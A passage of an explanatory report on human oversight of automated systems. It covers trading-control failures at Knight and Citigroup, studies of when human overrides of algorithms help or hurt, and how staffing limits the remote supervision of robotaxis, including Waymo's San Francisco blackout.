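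Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, and an investigator who knows the outcome can easily pick out the emails that mattered. The SEC also identified earlier safeguards that might have prevented the episode, including a check of the installation by a second technician. It mainly faulted Knight for lacking automatic limits. The router averaged nearly 1,500 trades a second, so even a prompt human response would have come after many thousands of trades. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies, triggered when a strategy lost too much money.

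### Citigroup's 711 warnings

At Citigroup's London trading business, overriding was too easy. On 2 May 2022, a trader who wanted to sell a collection of shares worth $58 million typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value, creating an order worth $444 billion. According to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of two British regulators that fined the firm, the trader then checked a field that should have shown the order's value. Because a data feed was down, the software had used a price of minus one, and the field showed minus 58 million, which the trader took as confirmation.

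A window then appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of them were "hard" blocks, which a trader cannot override. The other 646 were "soft" and could be overridden. The window had one button to override all the soft warnings and another to cancel the whole order. The trader overrode the soft warnings without scrolling down.

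The full list filled 40 screens. Forcing the trader to scroll through them might only have made the trader scroll faster, much as a long run of approval prompts can make an AI agent's user click through them faster. A single warning with the total value would have been better, but the soft warning meant to display the total showed the figure as unavailable. A second window showed the total for the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK", so better wording alone would probably not have been enough.

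The automatic limits worked better. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), hard blocks removed $248 billion of the order before it reached the trading algorithm, and other controls blocked or suspended a further $170 billion. The algorithm sold shares worth $1.4 billion, while several European share indices fell sharply, and the firm lost $48 million. A hard block on an order's total value would have stopped the whole order. Citigroup had applied one at its New York desk since 2013, but did not introduce one in London until 11 days after the error, when it set the limit at $4 billion.

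The staff who should have noticed didn't stop the order either. The team that normally monitored such trades was on leave. The desk covering for it received 284 alerts about oversized orders and did not escalate them, though its staff were phoning other trading desks to find out why the market had dropped. Another team, whose software filtered out most of the alerts, emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had spotted the mistake and cancelled the order. The trader had dismissed 646 warnings with one click but needed several attempts to cancel the order.

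### What a usable procedure specifies

A usable procedure specifies who may act, in response to what sign and by what means, and what happens next. The table gives illustrative answers for a trading router like Knight's and for a sepsis alert. A firm or hospital would have to test its own.

| | Trading router | Sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Who may act | Any trader or technician on duty, with a named deputy for absences | The nurse at the bedside |
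| On what sign | The router sends far more orders than customers' requests could need, or a position passes its limit | The nurse sees a reason why the recommended treatment could harm this patient |
| By what means | One control that disconnects the router from the market | A button that holds the treatment and pages a doctor |
| What happens next | Staff secure customers' outstanding orders, and a second technician checks the repair before anyone reconnects the router | A doctor decides within a set number of minutes while the nurse watches the patient, and another doctor takes over if the first doesn't answer |

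The sign for stopping a system should be something a person can observe without knowing the cause of the fault. Knight's technicians spent the crucial minutes diagnosing the fault, but anyone comparing the 212 orders coming in with the millions going out could have seen that the router was broken. If the sign is so sensitive that staff disconnect a healthy router every week, they will soon learn to wait. Employers can check a proposed limit against past records to see how often it would have triggered a needless stop.

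The person with permission also has to be on duty and know that the job is theirs. Citigroup's covering desk normally handled outside clients' orders and did not ordinarily monitor suspended orders from the firm's own traders. A handover listing the expected alerts and whom to call about each would take minutes.

Staff need to practise stopping the system under realistic conditions, or they may discover only in an emergency that the cancel button takes several attempts. They also need to know what state the system will be in after they stop it. Holding a dose for five minutes is usually safe, but a nurse who holds treatment for a patient in shock needs a doctor at once.

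Organisations also need rules for restarting a system and changing its limits. In March 2020, when the pandemic made share prices unusually volatile, Citigroup raised the price movement at which a control suspended trading in a share from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed the change for more than two years, and the higher limit was still in place on the day of the error. If the change had had an expiry date, someone would have had to decide whether the firm still needed it.

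## When do human overrides make results worse?

Shorter forms and better stop buttons make overriding easier, but results improve only if people override the right outputs. Employers who doubt that their staff can do this have a serious case for restricting overrides, and several field studies support them.

### How good an overseer has to be

Suppose a machine makes yes-or-no decisions and gets a share e of them wrong. Its overseer overrides a share c of the wrong outputs, which is her catch rate, and a share f of the right ones. She corrects ec mistakes per output and creates (1 − e)f new ones, so she reduces the number of mistakes only if

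c / f > (1 − e) / e

If a machine is wrong 10% of the time, an overseer's overrides improve results only if she is more than nine times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. With a machine that is wrong 1% of the time, she must be more than 99 times as likely. If she catches half of this second machine's errors, she can override only about one right output in 200 before her overrides make results worse. An overseer who improved results with last year's software could therefore make them worse with a more accurate version, even if she is just as good at the job.

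Employers often buy hiring software because people's judgments are inconsistent or prejudiced, and overrides can bring those problems back. Employers also can't easily tell whether a manager who overrode the software had relevant information that it lacked or simply liked the candidate.

The inequality weights all mistakes equally. If a missed error does w times as much harm as a needless override, the right-hand side becomes (1 − e) / (we). If w is 50, the overseer of the more accurate machine needs a ratio of only about two. The case for restricting overrides is therefore much stronger when selecting clerks for a job than when setting drug doses for children, where a missed error can do far more harm than a needless override.

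### Outcomes that nobody observes

To learn whether overrides help, researchers have to know what would have happened without them, but the decision often prevents them from observing this. They can't see how well a rejected applicant would have done the job, or whether a jailed defendant would have missed a court date if released.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired people for a simple service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire, and software rated them green, yellow or red. Recruiters saw the ratings but could hire whomever they preferred. The test seems to have helped, since people hired after its introduction stayed about 25% longer, allowing for differences between sites and hiring dates. Longer stays mattered to the firms because a typical worker spent the first several weeks in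 paid training and left after about three months.

The researchers counted an exception whenever a recruiter hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one in the same pool was not hired. They calculated an exception rate by dividing the total by the largest number of exceptions possible in that pool. For example, if three greens (higher-rated) and two yellows (lower-rated) apply for two jobs and the recruiter hires one of each, the yellow was chosen over two greens, so there are two exceptions out of a possible six. The average rate was 22%. Among 445 recruiters, those whose rate was one standard deviation higher (roughly 10 percentage points) hired people who stayed 6–7% less time. This comparison was between recruiters at the same site, and the result held when the researchers also accounted for the size and ratings of the applicant pools.

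To gauge how rejected applicants would have done, Hoffman and colleagues looked at people whom a recruiter passed over one month and hired later. Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance. The differences were clearer when reds had been hired first, with passed-over greens staying 14% longer than the reds and passed-over yellows 12% longer. If recruiters had spotted hidden strengths in the reds, we would expect the reds to have stayed longer. But the comparison leaves out applicants who had found other work by the time the recruiter came back to them.

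The firms' data also didn't include job offers, so a yellow hired after every green had declined would look like an exception even though the recruiter had followed the test. The result held in pools with at least as many greens as jobs, where this is less likely. Recruiters might also have accepted shorter stays in exchange for faster workers, but the researchers found no sign of this in the quarter of hires with data on hourly output.

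*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm used each defendant's age, criminal record and current charges to recommend release or detention. Judges rejected 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. By law, the judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ended.

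The researchers could see misconduct only among defendants whom judges released. To estimate misconduct among the rest, they relied on the court's rota, which assigned judges to defendants more or less by chance. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given risk score, so the misconduct rate among those defendants is close to what it would be if judges released all of them. The researchers plotted misconduct against release rates across judges and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for many risk scores to estimate the misconduct rate under the algorithm at any level of strictness.

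They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. A judge who releases 80% of defendants is compared with an algorithm that releases the 80% with the lowest scores. If she is stricter than the city's policy but agrees with the algorithm about who is riskier, their results will be the same. She does worse only if she chooses the wrong defendants to release.

On average, judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than chance. The results were similar when the researchers counted only new violent crimes, and when they estimated the missing outcomes in other ways. But these judges usually decided from a written report, before a hearing that lasted under five minutes. An overseer who has spent an hour with a client may have more to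 add.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) found that merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% at a retailer of car parts. Software recommended removing products from particular stores, and merchants could decide to keep them. For each of nearly 4,400 products, the retailer followed the software in about 15% of the stores concerned, chosen at random, and followed the merchants' decisions in the rest. The researchers could therefore observe the same product's profits under both decisions and did not have to estimate what would have happened without an override.

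### What the better overseers knew

The 10% of judges who beat the algorithm resembled the others in age, politics and experience, though fewer had worked in law enforcement. They overrode it about as often as the others did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in using information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

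Weaker judges also detained more unrelated, low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. A graph in *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, shows that their release rate fell by about 12 percentage points at its lowest. The better judges showed no such pattern.

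A court that wanted to allow overrides only from its better judges would struggle to identify them. Override rates don't show which judges are better, and Angelova and colleagues warn that most of their estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to rely on, even with an average of hundreds of cases per judge.

Merchants' overrides at the car-parts retailer also raised profits on products whose sales were still growing, but lowered them on mature and declining products. This is probably because software that learns from past sales has little data on new products, while a merchant may know which cars will soon need the part. Where sales have been steady for years, the merchant probably knows little that isn't already in the data.

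The best evidence in favour of overrides comes from a system that malfunctioned. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2020) studied staff who take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and use a risk score to help decide which to investigate. A technical fault made the tool miscalculate some of the information about families' earlier contact with child welfare services, and so produce wrong scores. The call workers were less likely to follow these scores than correct ones, and their freedom to disagree reduced the effect of the fault. The study examined real cases rather than a laboratory experiment with students.

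The study shows that these workers could tell many wrong scores from right ones, but not that they improved on the tool when it was working properly. They could also check the scores against an independent source, the correct history still in the agency's data system.

### Dividing the cases between person and machine

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experiments and found that people working with AI usually didn't beat the better of the two alone. On average, they did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (plausible range 0.07 to 0.39), although a combination should do better if people and machines are good at different cases. Combining them improved results where people had been better than the AI and worsened results where the AI had been better.

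More recent experiments also show a shortfall. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes a meta-analysis that AI agents update as new studies appear, and puts the shortfall at 0.35 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.52). The two ranges overlap, so the shortfall may not have grown. Both figures also use a demanding standard. If a hospital's doctors improve with AI but don't quite reach the AI's own level, the hospital counts as a failure even though its patients are better off than before.

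In these experiments, the person and the machine mostly worked on the same case. The alternative is to decide in advance which of them gets each case, and Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, worked out how to divide the cases. They asked people to judge whether factual statements were true, and gave them a link to a web search and an estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o of the probability that each statement was true. They had calibrated the estimates, so about 70% of statements with an estimate of 0.7 were true.

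Let V(x) be the probability that a person who sees the estimate x gives the right answer. Following the AI gives the right answer with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The machine should decide alone wherever

V(x) < max(x, 1 − x)

In a first stage with 1,501 people, this was the case when x was below 0.33 or above 0.69. At 0.5, where the AI did no better than chance, people were right 62% of the time, so their judgement was clearly useful. The researchers then had each person in a second group try five arrangements. The table also includes the AI's accuracy on its own.

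| Who decides | What the person sees of the AI's estimate | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| The person, always | Nothing | 68.9% |
| The person, always | The estimate | 72.3% |
| The person, always | A rough signal with three levels | 72.5% |
| The AI, always | No person involved | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise the person | Nothing about the particular case | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise the person | The estimate | 74.9% |

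Splitting the cases between the person and the AI gave better results than either alone. Nearly all the benefit came from giving each case to the right decision-maker. Showing people the estimate for the cases they kept added only 0.2 points, which could be chance.

People did badly on the AI's confident cases partly because they gave its estimates too little weight relative to their own opinions. They were overconfident in their own judgement, and 29% of the statements they rated as certainly false were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. In earlier work they had found the opposite among professional radiologists, who judged their own ability well but discounted the AI, so training that helps one group of overseers might not help another.

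People also tried less hard when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain of the truth than when it was undecided. This harmed their judgment only modestly here, but it is still a problem for anyone who relies on overseers to catch the AI's confident mistakes, because overseers pay the least attention to those cases.

The paper's August 2026 revision replaces GPT-4o's estimates with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, and predicts the results from people's behaviour in the original experiment. With web access, the newer model gets 86.4% of statements right alone. Letting a person make every final decision would lower that to 83.0%. Under the best division of cases, people would handle 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5%, and would add 0.4 percentage points to the AI's accuracy, down from 2.3. When the researchers checked 20 of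 the model's apparent mistakes, 12 involved wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

### Failures that averages hide

Automating the cases in which a system is confident is safe only while its confidence predicts accuracy as well as it did before. Agarwal and colleagues note that a designer can recalibrate a system as conditions slowly change. There is no time to do this when a fault is sudden. If the software at Ruth's hospital was confident in the doubled dose, a rule that automated confident cases would have sent that dose to the ward without a human check.

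Studies of average results can't show whether people are worth keeping to catch rare faults. Suppose a fault had affected one in every 1,000 of the bail cases, or about 38 in total. Even if the judges had corrected every one, the overall misconduct rate could have changed by at most 0.1 percentage points, which would be too small to detect alongside the 2.4-point harm from their other overrides.

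An invented example shows how the value of overrides depends on how much harm mistakes do. An overseer catches half of a machine's errors and needlessly overrides 5% of its correct outputs. The machine handles 1,000 cases a day and normally gets 1% wrong, so on a normal day she corrects five mistakes and introduces about 50. One day a year, a fault makes half the outputs wrong, and she corrects 250 mistakes and introduces 25. Over the year she still adds far more mistakes than she removes, so her overrides reduce total harm only if a mistake on the faulty day does more than about 72 times as much harm as one on a normal day. That ratio seems far-fetched in recruitment but may be realistic in pharmacy, if most needless overrides cause a few minutes' delay and a missed overdose can kill.

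The example's assumption that she still catches half the errors during the fault is optimistic. Skitka's students caught fewer than half of their aid's false instructions. The call workers did better with the faulty risk scores, but that is a single case, and nobody knows how many similar faults went unnoticed elsewhere.

An override button that only held an output for checking would limit the harm from mistaken overrides when the machine is working normally. When the machine is faulty, several holds in a row would be a reason to stop it.

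### Quotas, caps and the choice of cases

A minimum quota of overrides, meant to prove that overseers are paying attention, is hard to defend. If staff must change 5% of outputs and only 1% are wrong, at least four in five of their overrides will change correct outputs.

There is a better case for capping overrides. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that firms might limit exceptions, especially for recruiters who make many, and cite theoretical work in which a cap is sometimes the best policy. A recruiter allowed only a few overrides would have to save them for the candidates she felt surest about. But none of the firms tested a cap, and the finding that frequent overriders did worse doesn't show that making them override less would improve their choices. Hoffman and colleagues also warn that limits could demoralise managers and would waste the knowledge of the good ones. Among the bail judges,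 a cap would have restrained the best and the worst about equally.

Caps on overrides also fail when overrides are most needed. A limit that suits a machine with a 1% error rate runs out within the first hour of a fault that makes half its outputs wrong. naviHealth's length-of-stay target had a similar defect, since it made no allowance for months when many patients needed longer stays. If an employer caps overrides, it should exempt requests for a second look and decisions to stop the system, and treat a sudden rise in overrides towards the limit as a warning that the machine may be faulty.

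Pressure to follow an algorithm's recommendations does not necessarily improve results. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote and went back to normal soon afterwards, but defendants' misconduct hardly changed.

There is better evidence for choosing which cases people decide. The car-parts retailer could let merchants overrule the software on growing products and have them follow it on the rest, without identifying its best merchants. A child-welfare agency could direct its staff to calls where the score conflicts with the family's file. An employer would have to choose these cases again whenever it changed the software, as the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Sol shows. Somebody would also still need the authority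 to halt the automated decisions.

Dividing the cases between people and the AI can also reduce human work. In the fact-checking experiment, people who saw the AI's estimate spent an average of 45 seconds per statement when they decided every case. When the AI decided the high-confidence cases, the average human time across all statements fell to 20 seconds.

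## How many people does supervision need?

When machines take over some of the cases, an employer can give its overseers more time for the hard ones or employ fewer overseers. How many overseers it can safely cut depends on how much help the machines need and whether many of them need it at once.

### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of automated units that one person can supervise. The idea comes from robotics, where Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, based it on two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can run unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person then needs to put it right. With both measured in minutes,

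fan-out = NT / IT + 1

If a warehouse robot runs unattended for nine minutes (its neglect time) and then needs one minute of help, one person can supervise ten of them (the fan-out), because nine are running while she helps the tenth. A car that needs constant steering has a neglect time close to zero, so its fan-out is one. The same arithmetic applies to a person supervising several AI agents.

The formula assumes that the robots are alike, that they run independently, and that each needs help just as the person finishes with the previous one. It also assumes that she notices each problem immediately and remembers what that robot was doing.

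People departed from this in experiments with simulated robots. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, first measured neglect time by leaving a robot alone until it got stuck, but in practice people left robots alone for less time than that. They stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, and they gave robots short errands because they didn't trust them with long ones. Olsen and Wood also expected interaction time to grow with the number of robots, since the person has to work out which one needs help and why.

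A robot that needs help may also have to wait for it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add this waiting time (WT) to the formula:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each warehouse robot waits two minutes before its minute of help, fan-out falls from ten to four. Cummings and Mitchell tested the idea in a simulation in which each person supervised four military drones. Counting the waits lowered the predicted fan-out by up to 67%. Drones waited mostly because the person had not realised they needed help, and less because the person was busy with another drone. Even with highly automated drones that needed a person only for exceptions, the prediction fell by 36%. Cummings and Mitchell present the predicted number as an upper limit on what a person could manage, so an employer that staffs to exactly that number has no margin.

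### Why queues grow suddenly

Suppose a company runs 3,000 driverless cars, and each needs a remote agent's help once an hour, for one minute. One agent can then support up to 60 cars (a fan-out of 60), so 50 agents would be enough if requests were evenly spaced. Because requests arrive irregularly, the company has 70 agents on duty, of whom 50 are busy on average.

The average wait for an agent is

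average wait = P × h / (N − L)

where N is the number of agents, L is the number busy on average, h is the average time a request takes, and P is the probability that a new request finds every agent busy. As L approaches N, the bottom of the fraction shrinks towards zero while P rises towards one. The table gives the results for 70 agents if requests arrive at random and take a minute on average, some much less and some much more.

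| Requests per minute | How busy the agents are | Requests that have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 71% | 0.5% | under 0.1 seconds |
| 60 | 86% | 15% | 1 second |
| 65 | 93% | 44% | 5 seconds |
| 68 | 97% | 74% | 22 seconds |
| 69 | 99% | 86% | 52 seconds |

A team with an average wait of five seconds may still be unable to handle a few more cars, because going from 65 requests a minute to 69, an increase of 6%, makes the average wait ten times as long. People may also start making mistakes before the queue gets long. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance became significantly worse once operators were busy more than 70% of the time.

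The short waits in the table depend on the agents sharing one queue. If each agent looked after her own group of 43 cars, she would be just as busy, but the average wait at 50 requests a minute would be two and a half minutes, because a car would have to wait for its own agent even when others were free.

The queue grows whenever requests exceed 70 a minute. If requests double to 100 a minute, 30 more arrive each minute than the agents can answer. After ten minutes about 300 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait over four minutes. If requests then return to normal, the agents need another 15 minutes to clear the backlog.

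If each car's requests were independent of the others', the total would almost never double by chance. A surge like this happens when something affects many cars at once, such as a storm, a software fault or a closed bridge. A company that bases its staffing on ordinary days will have too few people when the cars most need them.

### What robotaxi companies disclose

The example's car and agent numbers come from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, but the request rate is invented. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that in February the company had a fleet of 3,000 vehicles and about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any given time. That is about 43 vehicles per agent, but the fleet includes parked and charging cars, so each agent covers fewer than that on the road.

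According to Waymo, the agents advise the cars and do not drive them. A car that meets something ambiguous sends an agent a question, and it can use or reject the answer. No agent continuously watches a car or group of cars. This avoids the main cause of delay in the drone simulation, because the agent doesn't have to notice that a car needs help. But it also means the agents can't catch a mistake when the car detects nothing ambiguous and sends no question.

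Waymo's figures put a limit on how much help the agents can give. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and the cars gave more than 400,000 rides a week. Even if the agents were always busy, they could give each ride an average of at most 106 seconds of attention, so people can't be driving most of the journeys. We can't tell from this limit how often the cars ask for help, since an agent could spend 106 seconds on one difficult question or a dozen easy ones.

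In early 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) how often their remote staff intervene. All seven refused to disclose this, according to his office's March report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Without that figure and the average time each request takes, outsiders can't calculate how busy the staff are or how large a surge in requests they could handle.

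The companies' letters to Markey explain some of the refusals. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, wrote only that the frequency varies (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo called its request rates and its ratio of agents to vehicles confidential business information, although it had published the two numbers needed to estimate that ratio roughly on the same day. Waymo said that it bases staffing on forecasts by city and time of day, that requests per mile have fallen over time, and that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. If so, a raw count of requests would exaggerate the agents' workload. Waymo could avoid this problem by publishing the share of time its agents are busy and how long the slowest answers take.

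Markey's report gives more attention to the signal delay between car and agent. Waymo puts this delay at 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines, who make up about half of all agents. The difference of a tenth of a second could matter if an agent were steering the car remotely, but when an agent is answering a question from a stationary car, a queue can add a thousand times as much delay.

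Philip Koopman, a computer-engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, disputes the distinction between advising and driving. He argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a person can count as a driver without having an accelerator pedal. The advice can affect safety whether or not giving it legally counts as driving. Markey's report cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from an agent. The car can reject bad advice, but that did not prevent the error, and a faster answer would not have helped.

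Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock requires far more than 70 employees. One post takes 168 hours a week to cover, so 70 posts need almost 300 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. According to the letters, Aurora's agents work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work shifts of seven hours and 45 minutes, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Covering those breaks requires more staff. The letters contain no evidence on whether May Mobility's agents make fewer mistakes as a result of this schedule.

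Zoox describes a different way to keep demand within its staff's capacity. It monitors how busy its agents are and, if necessary, brings in more agents, transfers work to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. Reducing the number of cars on the road can help within minutes, while training a new agent takes weeks (about 60 days at Motional).

Waymo's ratio may have changed since February. Herger (2026) reports in *4 Million Trips Per Month* that by September the company was operating in 13 metropolitan areas and was not disclosing its exact fleet sizes.

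### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a human agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and they wait for the reply.

Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the state's utilities commission that 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. Some lights were out from noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

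The cars stopped for two minutes or longer 1,593 times. Waymo says not all of these stops involved dark traffic lights, since ordinary congestion can also hold up a car that long. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it after the rest.

Waymo attributes the backlog to a concentrated spike in requests. The total number of junctions does not explain the delays. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. If every crossing had needed a one-minute answer, the work would have occupied about 11 agents between noon and 11 pm. The agents also had other cities to cover, and Waymo matches each request only with an agent certified to handle it, so far fewer agents may have been available for these questions than were on duty.

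Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law at Stanford University, observed that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so agents might have had to move particular cars first. An agent who takes the next request in the queue could spend a minute on a car that another car is still blocking.

Emergency dispatchers had to wait too. They called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the company take its cars off the streets.

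Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was new, and said they had worked in smaller power cuts. A redundant request takes an agent a few seconds when the fleet is small, but when one blackout affected hundreds of cars, the requests left cars standing in junctions. An employer that expands an automated system therefore has to review its safety checks as well as its headcount.

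Most of the changes that Waymo announced reduce the number of requests cars send to staff. Staff can now mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there send fewer requests. One person can supply this information to all the cars because their requests were all about the same event. Waymo also added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights. On the day of the power cut, almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of service.

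These measures may not help in a different emergency. Koopman told reporters that regulators should now require proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). After an earthquake, cars might face a cracked road, a fallen wire or a crowd, and each would need a different response.

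### Seconds per decision

Staffing also determines how long an overseer can spend on each case. The number of people needed is the number of cases multiplied by the time each case takes, divided by the hours one person works. If the number of cases grows and the number of staff doesn't, the time available for each case falls, even if no one decides to reduce it.

The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had used the PxDx system to refuse more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to 100 hours of work, less than a third of one doctor's working time over the period. At two minutes per claim, the doctors would have needed 10,000 hours, which is full-time work for about 29 doctors over the same period.

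Cigna replied that PxDx is a simple tool for matching codes, that it speeds up payment for common, low-cost procedures, and that it doesn't deny anyone care because the review happens after treatment. A refusal can still leave the patient with a bill. Cigna's description also makes the doctor's role harder to explain, because a signature adds little if the codes settle the matter, and 1.2 seconds is too short to find out what else matters if they don't. The 1.2 seconds is also only an average, which a doctor could match by signing a batch of 50 claims after a minute without opening any of them.

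The way employers assess staff can also shorten decisions. Motional evaluates its remote agents partly on how quickly they resolve requests, and Waymo measures both correctness and handling time. Handling time matters when a car is blocking a junction, but if it counts for more than correctness, agents have a reason to answer before they have looked properly, which would make the company's fan-out appear to improve.

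Some cases need more time than others. Ruth had about forty seconds for each of sixty orders, and opening a chart took three minutes. Opening all sixty charts would have added three hours to her evening, while opening six would have added 18 minutes. If her training had taught her which six to open, her hospital could have made time for them without filling the vacant post.

### Rules that set a minimum

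Some industries don't let employers reduce staff when there is little to do, even though fan-out suggests they could, because staffing must also protect against the overseer's own failures.

Airliners normally fly with two pilots at the controls. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency studied whether one could fly alone during the cruise, when there is least to do, while the other rested. In 2025 it concluded that, with current cockpits, flying this way could not be shown to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. One pilot can handle the ordinary workload of a cruise, but she might fall ill or fall asleep, nobody would check her work, and her colleague would need time to wake up fully before helping. Uber, by contrast, removed the second operator from its test cars. A second person does not guarantee safety, though. Air France 447 crashed even though two pilots were at the controls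 when its autopilot disconnected.

American nuclear plants have minimum crews too. A site with one reactor in operation must have at least four licensed operators on each shift, two of them senior. A senior operator must be in the control room and a licensed operator at the controls at all times. The regulator can accept fewer people for a different design. In 2021 it approved a plan by NuScale, which designs small reactors, for three operators to run up to 12 of them from one control room. The reactors can shut down and cool themselves without anyone acting, which gives them a very long neglect time.

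Chemical plants and refineries also limit the demands on each operator. Under guidance from EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes is acceptable in normal operation, and more than one a minute is very likely unacceptable. In emergencies, alarms arrive together. Before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms in under 11 minutes, or one every two to three seconds. Even split equally among four operators, that would have been one alarm each about every nine seconds. Engineers can help more by grouping the alarms that come from one fault than by adding operators, much as Waymo now marks a blackout once for all its cars.

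For driverless cars, regulators have tried both staffing ratios and response times. China long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*, though it has since relaxed the rule. At that ratio, a fleet of 3,000 cars on the road would need 1,000 operators on duty. A fixed ratio is easy to inspect, but it requires just as many operators for cars that need less help.

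California instead regulates how quickly companies answer the emergency services. Since 1 July 2026 they have had to staff a dedicated phone line so that someone who knows the vehicle's situation picks up within 30 seconds. Each company decides how many people that takes, but it must have enough to meet the limit even on a bad day. The rule doesn't cover how quickly agents answer requests from the cars. In another blackout, a company could meet it by moving agents from the cars to the phones, which would leave more cars stranded and lead to more calls from the police.

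## What happens when supervisors are removed after automation arrives?

Employers usually decide how many people they need based on the tasks in job descriptions, so once a machine takes over those tasks, the job looks unnecessary. But people also do useful things outside their job descriptions, such as noticing a colleague's mistake, and these stop when they leave.

### How a cut opens a gap

Suppose two pharmacists check every dose, and each misses one error in ten. If their lapses are unrelated, both miss only one error in a hundred, so removing one pharmacist makes missed errors ten times as common. In practice their lapses are probably related. Both may be tired at the end of a shift, and each may check less carefully because the other is there. If the second pharmacist catches only a fifth of what the first misses, the pair miss 8% of errors and the first alone misses 10%, so removing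 the second increases missed errors by only a quarter. Before removing a checker, an employer can find out which case applies by counting how often the second checker catches an error the first one missed.

People who used to do the work by hand also know which of the machine's data are unreliable. Ruth didn't know that the dosing software took the child's weight from the admissions desk, but a colleague who had once typed in those weights would have known. The employer may not notice the loss for months, until the machine makes an error that only the former staff would have recognised. By then they have other jobs, and the employer can't easily reverse the cut.

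The cases left for people also tend to be the hard ones. If a benefits office receives 1,000 claims a week, of which 900 take six minutes each and 100 take an hour each, automating the easy claims removes 90% of the claims but only 47% of the work. If the office also cuts 90% of its staff, the remaining staff have about 11 minutes for each claim that needs an hour.

The people who oversee automation also need supervision. If a company cuts their supervisors too, there may be nobody left to notice when an overseer stops paying attention.

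Removing a human check can sometimes help, as with the recruiters and bail judges whose overrides made results worse. The cases below can show how cutting supervisors leaves a gap in oversight, but not how often it does, because investigators tend to write reports about cuts that ended badly.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined both the car and the company in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

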